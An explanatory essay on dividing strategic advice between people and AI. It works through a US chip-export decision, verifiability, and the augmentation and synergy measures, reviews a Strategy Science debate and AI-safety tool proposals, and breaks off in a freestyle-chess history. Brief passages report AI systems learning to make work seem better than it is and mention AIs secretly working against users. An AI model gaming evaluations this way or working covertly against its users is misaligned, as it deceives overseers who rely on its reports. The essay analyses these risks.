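# Dividing strategic advice between people and AI, and what centaur chess shows about it

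## What dividing strategic advice between people and AI means

Strategic advising means helping a person or an organisation choose among long-term courses of action under uncertainty, often against others who respond. Foreign ministry planning staffs and management consultants both do it. In Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues' *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), a panel debate published in the journal *Strategy Science*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman uses a similar definition: deciding what an agent should do in future when the environment is uncertain and other agents compete.

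Clients have mostly bought strategic advice as a single package. AI makes it practical to buy it in parts, and some scholars propose that AI take the parts whose results someone can check, such as forecasts, calculation and search through options, while people keep deciding what question to ask and what matters. Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar on the same panel, wants to make more of strategy checkable so that AI can learn it. This assumes that advice can be divided, and the easiest way to see how far is to try dividing the advice on one real decision.

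### One export decision in six parts

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, presumed that it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the chip falls below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models, qualifies for this review. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau do not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before any chips leave the country.

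Decision analysts have a standard way to divide such a choice into parts. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists a frame, alternatives, information, values, the reasoning that combines them, and commitment to action. A slightly different division is more useful for sharing the work with a machine. We have to split information in two, because a forecast of next year's sales and a judgment about whether a policy serves its purpose need very different tests. We also leave out commitment, since it belongs to whoever takes the advice. That leaves six components, where a component is any task within the advice that someone could do separately.

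| Component | In the chip decision | Possible check | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: deciding what the problem is, which options count and what information is relevant | Is this about military risk, technological lead, trade, or relations with Beijing? | None that settles it; events may expose something the frame left out | Years, if ever |
| Option generation | Refuse everything, license case by case, cap performance or volume, sell freely | Lawyers and engineers can test whether an option is workable; nobody can show that the list is complete | Days to weeks |
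| Forecasts | How many chips will Chinese buyers take? Will American orders slip? | Company accounts, delivery records | A quarter to a year |
| Evaluation: judging how far each option serves each aim | Do H200 sales lengthen or shorten the American lead? | Indirect evidence only, because the government tries one option | Several years |
| Value weights | How much export revenue is worth a month of lead? | None, beyond consistency with the same official's other choices | Never |
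| Integration: combining the outputs of several components into one decision | License or refuse | The outcome of the whole, mixed with luck | Years |

The forecasts are the easy part to check. The bureau estimated that the new policy would bring in 100 more licence applications a year, and it can count them in January 2027. Sales forecasts are just as easy to check. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. A forecast of autumn sales made in January could have been checked by November.

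Strategic advice is hard to evaluate. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The claim has no date or measure. Even with both, it would be a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if a given action is taken. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the bureau had kept refusing the sales in 2026. Nvidia's unexplained halt makes evaluation harder still, because if the American lead has grown by 2030, the cause may be the sales, the halt or neither.

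The value weights rest on value judgments, which are decisions about which outcomes are better and how to trade them off. If one official would give up a billion dollars of exports for a month of technological lead and a colleague would not, neither has made a mistake that accounts or laboratories could reveal.

Framing is harder to see because it comes before everything else. The bureau's text presents the aim as keeping the United States technologically superior. Reuters traces the same policy to a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. An adviser who saw the chips as a concession in a wider negotiation would want to know what Beijing had offered in return, which a comparison of processor speeds would not cover. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that by mid-November Washington was also tightening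 its controls on Chinese companies that use American chips through data centres overseas. Even good advice on which chips may cross the border would miss a company that rents them abroad.

All these weaknesses carry over into integration. Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016), a consultancy's one-page summary of the same six requirements that Spetzler and colleagues list, compares them to a chain and says a decision can be no better than its weakest link. This rule of thumb is probably too strict, but it illustrates the worry that, when the work is divided, excellent machine forecasts may do little for a badly framed decision.

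### What makes a component verifiable

A component is verifiable when someone can check its result against an outcome, a proof or a reliable test soon enough to learn from it. Some components are more verifiable than others.

A formal proof is among the easiest kinds of work to check, because a computer can verify each step and anyone who doubts the verdict can run the check again. A forecast that resolves in a month is harder to check, partly because of the wait and partly because a single result is noisy. A forecaster who gave 70 per cent to an event that didn't happen may still have judged well, and it takes dozens of forecasts to tell. Fifty one-month questions will supply fifty results next month, but a ten-year plan produces only one result. An adviser might see three or four such results in a career, each under different conditions.

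In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it gives a graded score as well as a pass or fail. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His example of a task that is hard to verify is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Most of the chip decision is also slow to test. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, adds a requirement in a passage quoted by Willison (2025): the environment must be resettable so that a system can make a fresh attempt, which is impossible for a government after a year of trade policy.

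Wei's "law" is a practitioner's generalisation, and the evidence for it is a little circular. He points out that AI has so far solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks seldom become popular, so there are few to compare with the easy ones. The mechanism is still believable, because a system that gets a clear signal after every attempt has more to learn from than one that waits ten years for it.

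Carlsmith uses a coarser scale in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay about handing AI systems the research meant to make AI safe. He distinguishes work judged only by whether some number went up, work that ordinary science or mathematics can assess, and conceptual work, which people can assess mostly just by thinking about it. His examples of conceptual work are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. The chip decision involves all three kinds of work. A laboratory can measure a processor, economists can estimate whether exports delay domestic orders, and people still argue about what a technological lead is for.

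One risk is treating what is convenient to check as the aim. The most verifiable item in the bureau's policy is the laboratory test, which measures the chip, but the policy's aim concerns the relative strength of two countries. Chess research also leans toward what is easy to check. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 groups of recent chess studies by the stage of reasoning they examined. Sixty-three looked at the choice of a move, which a computer can grade at once, and only 17 looked at longer-range planning.

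Verifiability is also not enough on its own for an organisation to hand over a decision. The introductory essay to the *Strategy Science* special issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, names three further conditions: the organisation can contain or reverse an error, it can define a good result without inviting people to game the measure, and someone is accountable for the result. Chip exports are hard to reverse because shipped processors do not come back. The essay predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, which need not be where the reasoning is deepest. In the essay's division of work, AI produces forecasts, estimates and candidate ideas, while people define the problem and authorise the commitment.

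The boundary is somewhat blurry, because choosing which forecasts to ask for is already part of framing the problem. Hullman expects people to keep supplying goals and checking that a strategy reflects them, but also thinks language models can help a strategist notice gaps in a vague problem statement. So the proposal is best read as being about who decides each component, though both people and AI may contribute to any of them.

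### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a division of labour works is partly a matter of measurement, and two measures are easy to confuse. Write P(X) for the performance of X on some task, with H for the human, A for the AI and H+A for the two together. Then:

Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is how much better a person performs with AI than without it. Synergy is how much better the person and the AI perform together than the better of the two performs alone. Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, an AI gets 80, and the person using the AI's advice gets 72. Augmentation is 72 − 60 = 12, and synergy is 72 − 80 = −8. The advice improves the person's decisions, but the organisation would do better using the AI alone.

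The loss comes from overrides, in which a person rejects the AI's recommendation and does something else. The AI alone gets 80 of 100 answers right. If the person overrides 14 of those and corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones, the total is 80 − 14 + 6 = 72. When the AI is the stronger member, synergy is positive only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil. A better AI makes that harder, because at 95 out of 100 there are five errors left to correct and 95 right answers to spoil.

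Real experiments produce both patterns. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe one that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent, so augmentation was 14 points and synergy was −4. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent, so both measures were 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

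Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (augmentation of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (synergy of −0.23). Both figures are in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. Synergy was 0.46 where the human was stronger than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was stronger. Their follow-up on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) draws on 420 papers and found augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35. Measuring synergy requires the AI's result on the same task with no human involved, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in that study had one. Much of the research on people working with AI therefore cannot show whether the people were needed.

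The proposal recommends dividing the work, and the evidence on this is thin but mildly encouraging. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks to the human and the AI in advance. The average effect was positive, but chance could explain it. In the 2026 data, teams with some division of labour did better on both measures, but the analysis was exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

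Both formulas also need a performance score, P. They work for hotel reviews because each review is either fake or genuine. No comparable score exists for value weights, and a person's skill at framing affects P only if it improves a measured outcome. Negative synergy on a classification task is therefore weak evidence against human framing, but few measurements support human framing either. Augmentation remains the more useful measure where law or ethics requires a person to decide.

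### What the cases have to settle

Chess has one of the longest records on whether people keep adding anything as AI improves. An engine is a program that analyses positions and recommends moves, and a centaur is a human–computer team in which the human makes the final choice. In freestyle chess, players may use any engines, databases and human helpers during the game (the name later also came to mean chess with shuffled starting positions). Centaurs once had a lead over engines playing alone, but it shrank. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a human paired with a much stronger machine has fewer and fewer chances to improve its choice and just as many to make it worse, but may still be useful in setting objectives or choosing tools. The human contribution might shift to those tasks, or it might disappear.

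The other question is whether people can combine outputs they cannot check. The licensing official, for example, might have one AI's forecast of Chinese demand and another's assessment of the military risk, with no way to redo either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways this goes wrong. People accept a bad recommendation because the system seems authoritative (automation bias), or reject a good one because they do not understand it. They also grow less watchful after a run of accurate outputs, which can make the next error harder to catch. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which is about AI tools that help people work out what is true, Forethought expects that building such tools will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones or keeping the tools accurate where accuracy is hard to verify.

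Both questions are more pressing because AI may become very good at checkable work before anyone can trust its judgment on the rest. AI research itself has many clear measures of success, and *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the leading companies already use AI to speed up their research. If AI's engineering skill advances before its judgment can be trusted, governments will face more decisions like the one on the H200, and face them faster, with better forecasts but no better way to weigh them.

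Nobody knows how long such a gap would last. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on which strategic questions people should leave for later AI systems, estimates that capacity for strategic research will grow a hundredfold in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. It acknowledges that the order in which the abilities will arrive is unknown. A commenter replied that even a 50 per cent chance of abundant AI help later only halves the value of doing the work now.

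## The proposal to make strategy checkable so that AI can do part of it

In August 2025 the journal *Strategy Science* and a laboratory at the University of Utah brought together seven scholars to debate whether AI can do strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, published in March 2026, collects the scholars' remarks as short essays. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan made the fullest case for giving part of the work to machines, and most of the other essays can be read as replies to him.

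### Csaszar's case

Csaszar defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value. This depends on foresight, the ability to predict which course of action will turn out better, and he thinks organisations achieve foresight through three mechanisms. Representation is the strategists' picture of the problem, search is how they find possible actions, and aggregation is how an organisation combines different people's judgments. Human limits affect all three, because executives reason with simple models and limit how many options they consider, and teams suffer from social friction. Software can use a model with far more variables, go through millions of pairings of business model and market, and consult a simulated panel of experts who have no rivalries.

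In his proposal, language models would be components of a larger system that also includes search software, the firm's private data, simulations and experiments. Over several rounds, one AI agent might draft a plan, another argue against it, a third play the competitors and a fourth play the customers. He dismisses the image of a chief executive asking a chatbot what to do next as a caricature.

Csaszar's precedent is chess and Go, where programs combine a fairly rough evaluation of each position with a search through billions of moves. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a company lacks two advantages that a chess program has. The program can work out from the rules exactly which position follows from a move, and finished games expose its bad evaluations. If a program that scores business plans makes random errors, the highest-scoring plan out of a million will usually fall further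 short of its score than the highest-scoring plan out of ten, because errors will have inflated its score more.

Csaszar answers that the scoring has to improve first. Every win or loss in chess gives a learning system a clear signal, which strategy usually lacks. He therefore sees the decisive question as whether scholars can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn it. For now he would use AI where outcomes are verifiable and feedback is quick, and keep human oversight where stakes are high and feedback is weak or ambiguous. Some decisions fit both descriptions. In a takeover, the bidder learns quickly whether its bid succeeded, but very slowly whether the company was worth buying.

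### What the tests would measure

Csaszar wants strategy scholars to build three kinds of test. Prediction benchmarks would test a system's forecasts of events such as how a share price will react to a strategic announcement or how a product launch will go. In expert comparisons, people would rate AI plans against human plans for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Capability assessments would cover what a board might want to know about a future chief executive, such as knowledge of the industry, attitude to risk and skill at causal reasoning.

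Only the prediction benchmarks compare an answer with an outcome. An expert's rating shows how good a plan seems to a reader, so a system that learns from ratings may learn to impress readers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives this worry some support from experience. It reports that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where checking is hard.

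Prediction benchmarks give quick results partly because they use a stand-in for success. A share price reacts to an acquisition within days because it reflects what investors expect, long before anyone knows whether the acquisition worked. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal's special issue, describes a paper in which Kumar and colleagues found that machine-learning models trained on past deals could predict this reaction better than human decision makers. That is a useful skill, but a system rewarded for it would learn to find deals that investors like.

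Other researchers are building harder tests. Allen and McDonald, also in the special issue, put language models through a business simulation with irreversible moves over several periods and delayed, noisy feedback. According to the editors, the models had improved impressively overall, but the newest ones coped worse with strategic uncertainty than earlier ones. The models tested predate March 2026, and the simulation had no real competitors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) uses a tournament of real ventures whose outcomes nobody could know in advance, and it treats the models as forecasters in their own right instead of as aids to a human.

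Csaszar also sets out five propositions for researchers to test:

1. People working with AI will outperform people without it on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes.
2. Firms that build their decision processes around AI, adapt their organisation and use their own data will gain a lasting advantage, even though rivals can buy the same tools.
3. Organisations that use AI for foresight will move resources more effectively under uncertainty and outperform competitors.
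4. Groups of AI agents that debate and filter options will do better than a single prompt.
5. Systems that combine generation, evaluation and large-scale search will find options that human teams overlook.

The first proposition is about augmentation, so it could be true even if people made the AI's results worse, as they did with the fake hotel reviews. In the same debate, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School suggests a better design, based on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which strategies for the prisoner's dilemma competed against each other. Lakhani would set complex strategic challenges for humans alone, humans with AI and eventually AI agents alone, which would provide the three results needed to test for synergy. The second and third propositions are much harder to test because firms that adopt AI early probably differ from other firms in many ways, and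 a lasting advantage takes years to observe.

### Whether AI can produce anything new

Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, thinks the whole programme is misconceived. He argues that AI learns from the past, whereas strategy depends on causal theories about the future. He asks readers to imagine a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. The model would describe the theory as wrong, because nearly all its training texts contradicted it. Researchers in Zurich have since built a similar family of models, Ranke-4B, each trained only on texts from before a cutoff date such as 1913. Felin says such models can only summarise how people of the time talked about the future.

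Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience. Lakhani adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research. Neither reply shows that AI can do the same, but there is now better evidence from mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs step by step, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No earlier text contained the proof. If Claude found it by recombining what it had read, then recombination can produce new results, and Felin's claim that language models cannot go beyond their training data does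 not hold in general.

AI may still be poor at inventing causal theories about markets that do not yet exist. In the mathematical case, Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem 167 years earlier, a mathematician guided the work, and a computer could check every step. A strategist often has to find the problem first, and no proof can show how customers or rivals will behave. That limit would come as much from the lack of a way to check the theories as from the training on past data that Felin blames. This brings his position closer to Csaszar's.

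The 1633 example is also a little unfair, since most educated people then would have given the same answer as the model. A fairer test would ask a model with an early cut-off date about the years that followed and score its answers against those of people at the time. Felin's thought experiment could become one of Csaszar's benchmarks in this way. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools, recommends models with historical cut-offs for roughly this purpose.

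Felin also thinks that only a theory can pick out the few combinations worth trying from the vast number possible. He objects, too, that AI learns what works across a population, while a strategy has to work for one firm, often because that firm sees value where others don't. He cites a study by Gius in which disagreement among the judges of start-ups was the best predictor of success, and another in which venture capitalists who used data tools backed fewer of the unusual companies that became huge. A simulated panel that averaged its members' opinions would lose the disagreement, but software can measure disagreement as easily as an average. Gius's finding is also a pattern across many start-ups, which is the kind of thing Felin says AI learns.

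Lakhani thinks Felin compares AI with an idealised strategist, when real executives rarely reason from formal causal models and work with incomplete information. He also points out that human experts are fallible, citing a German study in which experienced dentists missed about 49 per cent of the problems they were looking for. It is fair to compare AI with real people, but doing so in strategy again raises the problem of measurement. Dentists' error rates can be calculated because a diagnosis is either right or wrong, and nobody has a comparable figure for chief executives.

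AI may not give a firm an advantage if its competitors have the same tools. Csaszar answers that everybody could get the internet in 1995, but only a few firms, such as Amazon and Google, saw what to build with it. In the last paper of the special issue, Neshenko and Ryall model competition among AI systems that learn from feedback and look only a limited distance ahead. These systems can settle into stable patterns in which innovation stops until people introduce a new idea of how the market works. This result depends on the assumption of limited foresight, which might not hold for better systems.

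### One recommendation or a visible disagreement

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, worries more about how AI presents its results than about what it can do. He reports that reasoning models that learn to reach correct answers develop something like an internal debate, which gets more intense on harder problems. Commercial products then reduce this debate to a single polished recommendation, which users tend to accept without much thought. Evans would show users the disagreement instead, partly because people in his experiments were better at telling true from false when they watched AIs argue opposite sides.

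Csaszar and Evans both want AI agents to argue, and differ mainly over whether the executive sees the argument. In Csaszar's system, debate filters the options before they reach the executive, while Evans wants the executive to take part. Evans's version leaves more of the integration to people but takes more of the executive's time, which would be a serious drawback for someone who wanted AI to speed up decisions.

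Evans also found that scientists who adopted AI tools earned 160 per cent more citations, but the range of questions they studied shrank as they moved towards established areas with plenty of data. The tools may not explain all of this, because scientists who adopt AI early may differ from their colleagues in other ways. But if the tools explain much of it, strategists with excellent benchmarks may likewise drift towards the questions the benchmarks cover.

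### Framing, goals and values

Mari Sako, who studies management at Oxford, asks what problem all this search is supposed to solve. She compares strategists with doctors and lawyers, who diagnose a problem, reason about it and then act. AI can take over much of the diagnosis and some of the reasoning, but acting requires judgment about a particular case. Someone also has to frame the problem first, because clients, unlike people who set exams, often don't know what the problem is.

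Sako also borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. A task is easy to learn when a simple relationship connects an action to an outcome that people can observe and measure reliably. It is hard to learn when the right action depends on many features of the context, as Sako thinks it does in much of strategy. Csaszar would say that better tests can make hard-to-learn tasks easy to learn, and Sako allows that this may happen. She would then want a separate debate about whether people should hand those tasks to AI.

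Hullman, the computer scientist whose definition of strategy opened the previous section, sees verification as the bottleneck. Language models can find one stated fact in a very long document but can be surprisingly bad at noticing what is missing from it, and this weakness matters when they help to frame a problem. Her evidence dates from early 2026 or before, so newer models may do better. Her other argument applies however good the model is. Organisations refine their goals while they work, so nobody can write the goals down at the start and leave the rest to a machine. For example, the official who licenses chips might ask for sales forecasts, learn that Chinese companies can rent American chips abroad, and realise that the real aim was to limit their access to computing power, wherever it is located.

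None of this shows that framing is beyond AI, and Sako accepts that AI search could suggest new problems to work on. The editors' introduction calls framing at its most inventive "a distinctly human activity". But its reason for relying on human judgment there is that the data needed to evaluate a really new strategy do not exist until somebody launches it. That makes a frame hard to score whether a person or an AI proposed it.

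*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is steering a body of research, which involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. If human judgment is systematically flawed on these tasks, people cannot reliably assess an AI's work, but their own work is suspect too, which weakens the case for reserving the tasks for people. Partial checks are still possible. After a strategy fails, its owners can ask whether the original framing of the problem included the cause of the failure. They can also have a person and an AI frame the same problem separately and see whether either left out something the other considers essential.

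Values are different because predicting an official's choices well does not give an AI the right to make them. An AI could learn to predict which trade-offs the official would make, and the official's own choices would show whether it was right. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, who was also OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, separates what AI can do from what people will let it do, and expects that a human will have to answer for whether a strategy succeeds. People may therefore keep framing only until someone can tell how well a machine does it, but better AI does not weaken their claim to the value judgments, which rests on whose decision it is.

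### Whether strategy comes apart

Csaszar's plan requires that strategy can be divided into separate parts. In *When AI writes your strategy, what's left for you?*, Johan Roos (2026), a professor of strategy at Hult International Business School, denies that it can. He argues against the common advice to let AI scan the environment and analyse competitors while people make the final decision. Strategy "is not modular", he writes. In his view, insight comes from wrestling with tensions and trade-offs, and people who hand over the analysis also lose what they would have learned by doing it.

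Roos's objection combines a claim about decisions, that they depend on each other, with a claim about people, that they understand a problem by working through it. A formal model helps with the first. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, builds on a theory by the economist Eric Van den Steen, who defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that optimally guides the other choices. A firm makes several decisions, and decision k brings in revenue of

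Rₖ = αₖ × 1(dₖ = Tₖ) + Σ γₖₗ × 1(dₖ fits dₗ)

Here dₖ is the choice the firm makes and Tₖ is the choice that would be best if the decision stood alone. The function 1( ) equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. αₖ is the value of getting the decision right by itself, γₖₗ is the value of making it fit another decision l, and the sum runs over all the other decisions. Total revenue is the sum of Rₖ over all decisions.

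Suppose a firm has to choose a market position and a production method. Considered separately, luxury is the best position and mass production is the best method, but luxury goods fit only with small-batch production. Each choice that is best on its own adds 3 to revenue, and a fit between the two choices adds 2 to each decision's revenue, or 4 in total. Two advisers who work separately will recommend luxury and mass production, for 3 + 3 = 6. An adviser who sees both decisions will recommend luxury and small batches, for 3 + 4 = 7. If the fit adds only 1 to each decision's revenue, the coordinated plan brings in 3 + 2 = 5, which is less than the 6 from separate advice.

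Modularity is therefore a matter of degree. When every γ is zero, the firm can hand out its decisions separately and lose nothing, and the larger the γs are, the more it loses. An easy remedy is to settle on luxury first and then ask for the best way to make luxury goods, which is how a strategy works on Van den Steen's definition. Interdependence is a reason to hand out work in the right order and make somebody responsible for how the decisions fit together. But this requires somebody to know that the two decisions interact. If one AI handles the market data, another handles the factory costs and no person looks closely at either, the firm may never notice the interaction. The arithmetic does not resolve this part of Roos's objection.

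The claim about learning is harder to assess. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a foresight practitioner similarly argued that the main benefit of scenario planning often comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future for a while. If a computer does it for them, they said, people may lose the skill and may accept the four options on the screen as the only ones. Kanis and colleagues' experiment in the special issue gives this some support, since access to a language model gave people a broader but shallower picture of a strategic problem and did not improve their foresight. But the experiment is evidence about one exercise, while the claim is about what happens to strategists over years.

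Roos's practical advice is milder than his objection. He recommends using AI to scan the environment, recognise patterns, generate options and stress-test scenarios, which covers most of what he says cannot be separated out. He adds that before acting on an argument, the team must reconstruct its claim, its evidence, and the reason the evidence supports the claim. He would also require a case for the opposite conclusion.

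An exploratory study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, also in the special issue, suggests a good way to divide the work. They asked people and eight language models to find analogies for business problems. The people often overlooked valid analogies but rarely misapplied one. The models missed very few but also offered many that did not really fit. AI could therefore gather the analogies and people could throw out the bad ones. This would work only if people judged a long list of plausible suggestions as carefully as they judged the few they thought of themselves.

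### How much authority to hand over

An organisation that has divided the tasks still has to decide who has the final say on each. The editors' introduction to the special issue treats reasoning and authority as separate ladders. The reasoning ladder has four levels:

1. Predicting what will happen if current trends continue.
2. Estimating the effect of a familiar action. Shoppers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, but that does not show that putting the two side by side will sell more of either.
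3. Judging an action the firm has never tried, as Apple did when it extended its success with phone chips to laptops.
4. Building a new causal model for a product or business that does not exist yet.

The authority ladder runs from an analyst who summarises information, through an associate who proposes options and a unit manager who takes recurring decisions within fixed limits, to a chief executive who commits the whole firm. The editors keep the two ladders apart because AI might climb the authority ladder without climbing the other. Their example is algorithmic trading. Once firms could measure that machines traded better, competition pushed them to hand decisions to the machines, whether or not the machines reasoned like traders.

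In Gans's model, a strategist can get others to follow a plan by persuading them or by controlling the decisions directly. The more they trust the strategist's judgment, the less control adds. If AI is most convincing where data are plentiful, it needs the least formal authority in the areas where it is best. Gans assumes those strengths and calls the paper a thought experiment, so the result shows how trust and control trade off but is not evidence about what AI is good at.

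Gans's *AI as strategist*, a magazine version of the argument, applies it to particular decisions. A retailer's AI can recommend how much stock each store should hold, and managers will follow it because they can see that it works. People should decide whether the brand suits a new country's culture. A drug company might let AI manage the design of clinical trials while people choose which molecules to pursue. Other decisions, such as which production technology to use, fall in between because data exist but people still disagree. For these, Gans would sometimes give AI formal control from the start, under human oversight, so that it can build a track record, and relax the control as trust grows. The special issue's editors instead expect authority to come after a track record. Gans's order makes sense where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but it would be reckless for a merger.

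### Proposals from AI safety writers

People who work on AI safety have arrived at similar designs for a different reason. They worry that AI progress will force governments and companies to make very large decisions quickly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up particular AI tools so that they arrive before the dangers they could help with. Much like Csaszar's programme, it recommends automating tasks that recur often and have clear inputs and outputs, and building ways to grade performance. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, draws on that work but is more cautious about how many people should join in. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing far more over to AI.

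| Proposal | Work for AI | Work for people | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting on demand (Forethought) | Turn a loose question into precise ones, find base rates, estimate probabilities, explain them | Ask the question, act on the answer | Score each forecast when the outcome is known |
| Automated scenario planning (Forethought) | Simulate the actors hundreds of times, judge the effects of their moves, report turning points | Describe the situation and the proposed action, choose key assumptions | Run it on past events; compare near-term results with prediction markets |
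| Automated analysis of public information (Forethought) | Infer the likely motives and hidden facts behind an action or statement | Decide what to look into and what to believe | Build a record on cases where the truth comes out later |
| Negotiation tools (Forethought, 80,000 Hours) | Search a large range of possible agreements and propose some | Set the aims, accept or refuse | Benchmarks that somebody still has to build |
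| Fact-checking and policy modelling (80,000 Hours) | Evaluate claims, model the effects of different policies | Choose the policy | Good for facts, weaker for policies nobody adopts |
| Full deference (Redwood Research) | Nearly all safety research, risk management and strategic decisions | Long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth | Mostly tests before the handover |

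The line between the columns is blurry. Forethought's forecasting tool would take a question such as how good British AI will be in two years and pick a few measurable versions of it, perhaps with feedback from the user. Picking those measures is part of framing the question. The scenario tool relies on an AI "game master" to judge how much each move matters, which is evaluation, the component that was so hard to check in the chip decision. Forethought admits that a bias in the game master would affect everything that follows, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. It still sees some value in an unvalidated tool, because scenario planning has always been more about stretching people's thinking than predicting the future.

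Some of these tools also deal with questions of value. Forethought's 2025 proposal includes AI that helps people with moral reflection or tackles hard philosophical questions directly, and 80,000 Hours lists similar tools as a more speculative possibility. A tool that helps an official think through a trade-off leaves the decision with the official, but one that answers the question for them comes much closer to making the value judgment.

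Both organisations worry about misuse. Forethought notes that if more computing power improves foresight, rich actors could outmanoeuvre everyone else. 80,000 Hours considers fact-checkers much safer to build than tools that use strategic planning or persuasion, because AI that plans very well could end up disempowering people. On that view, some parts of strategic advice are risky to automate even when AI does them well. Csaszar's rule about feedback and stakes does not cover this risk.

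Current practice is much more modest. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in strategic foresight* (2025) found that most foresight practitioners used AI for research and analysis, and that only a smaller group was trying it as a partner in designing scenarios. The 167 experts surveyed valued AI mainly for saving time, and many doubted that its forward-looking analysis was good enough for their work.

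Redwood Research expects that people who insist on making strategic decisions themselves will eventually be too slow to compete, so it asks what AI would have to be like for people to hand those decisions over safely. The AI would need good judgment even where feedback is poor or absent, which is where Csaszar wants humans in charge. Redwood Research allows for a period in which people keep doing the strategy because AI can be trusted with everything else, and it would much prefer more time before any handover. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* mostly sets aside the possibility that the AIs are secretly working against their users, which it treats as a separate problem.

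*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also predicts that AI will go from being a tool to taking an active part in inquiry. If that happens, the division in which people frame the questions and machines answer them may not last long. Anyone who lets AI frame the questions too will need a way to tell whether its strategic judgment is good enough. The benchmarks Csaszar wants would help mainly with the parts of that judgment that have outcomes to score.

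## Freestyle chess, 1998 to 2008: what the human partner added

Chess players deliberately tested what people and computers could do together. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov (2010) describes the idea that followed, which was for a person and a computer to play "as partners" and produce the best chess anyone had seen.

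### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Kasparov tried playing with a chess engine's help in June 1998, in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, they played six games, with an hour each per game. Both had engines throughout, but they could consult a database of a million past games only in games three and four. The match ended 3–3. It could not show what the humans or the engines had added, because neither played alone.

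Grandmasters played more such matches at León until 2002. In August 2004 Playchess, an internet chess server run by the German company ChessBase, held a blitz tournament that allowed any kind of help. The rules in ChessBase's *Freestyle Blitz Tournament August 7* required every team to name a human leader, even if the team was a single program.

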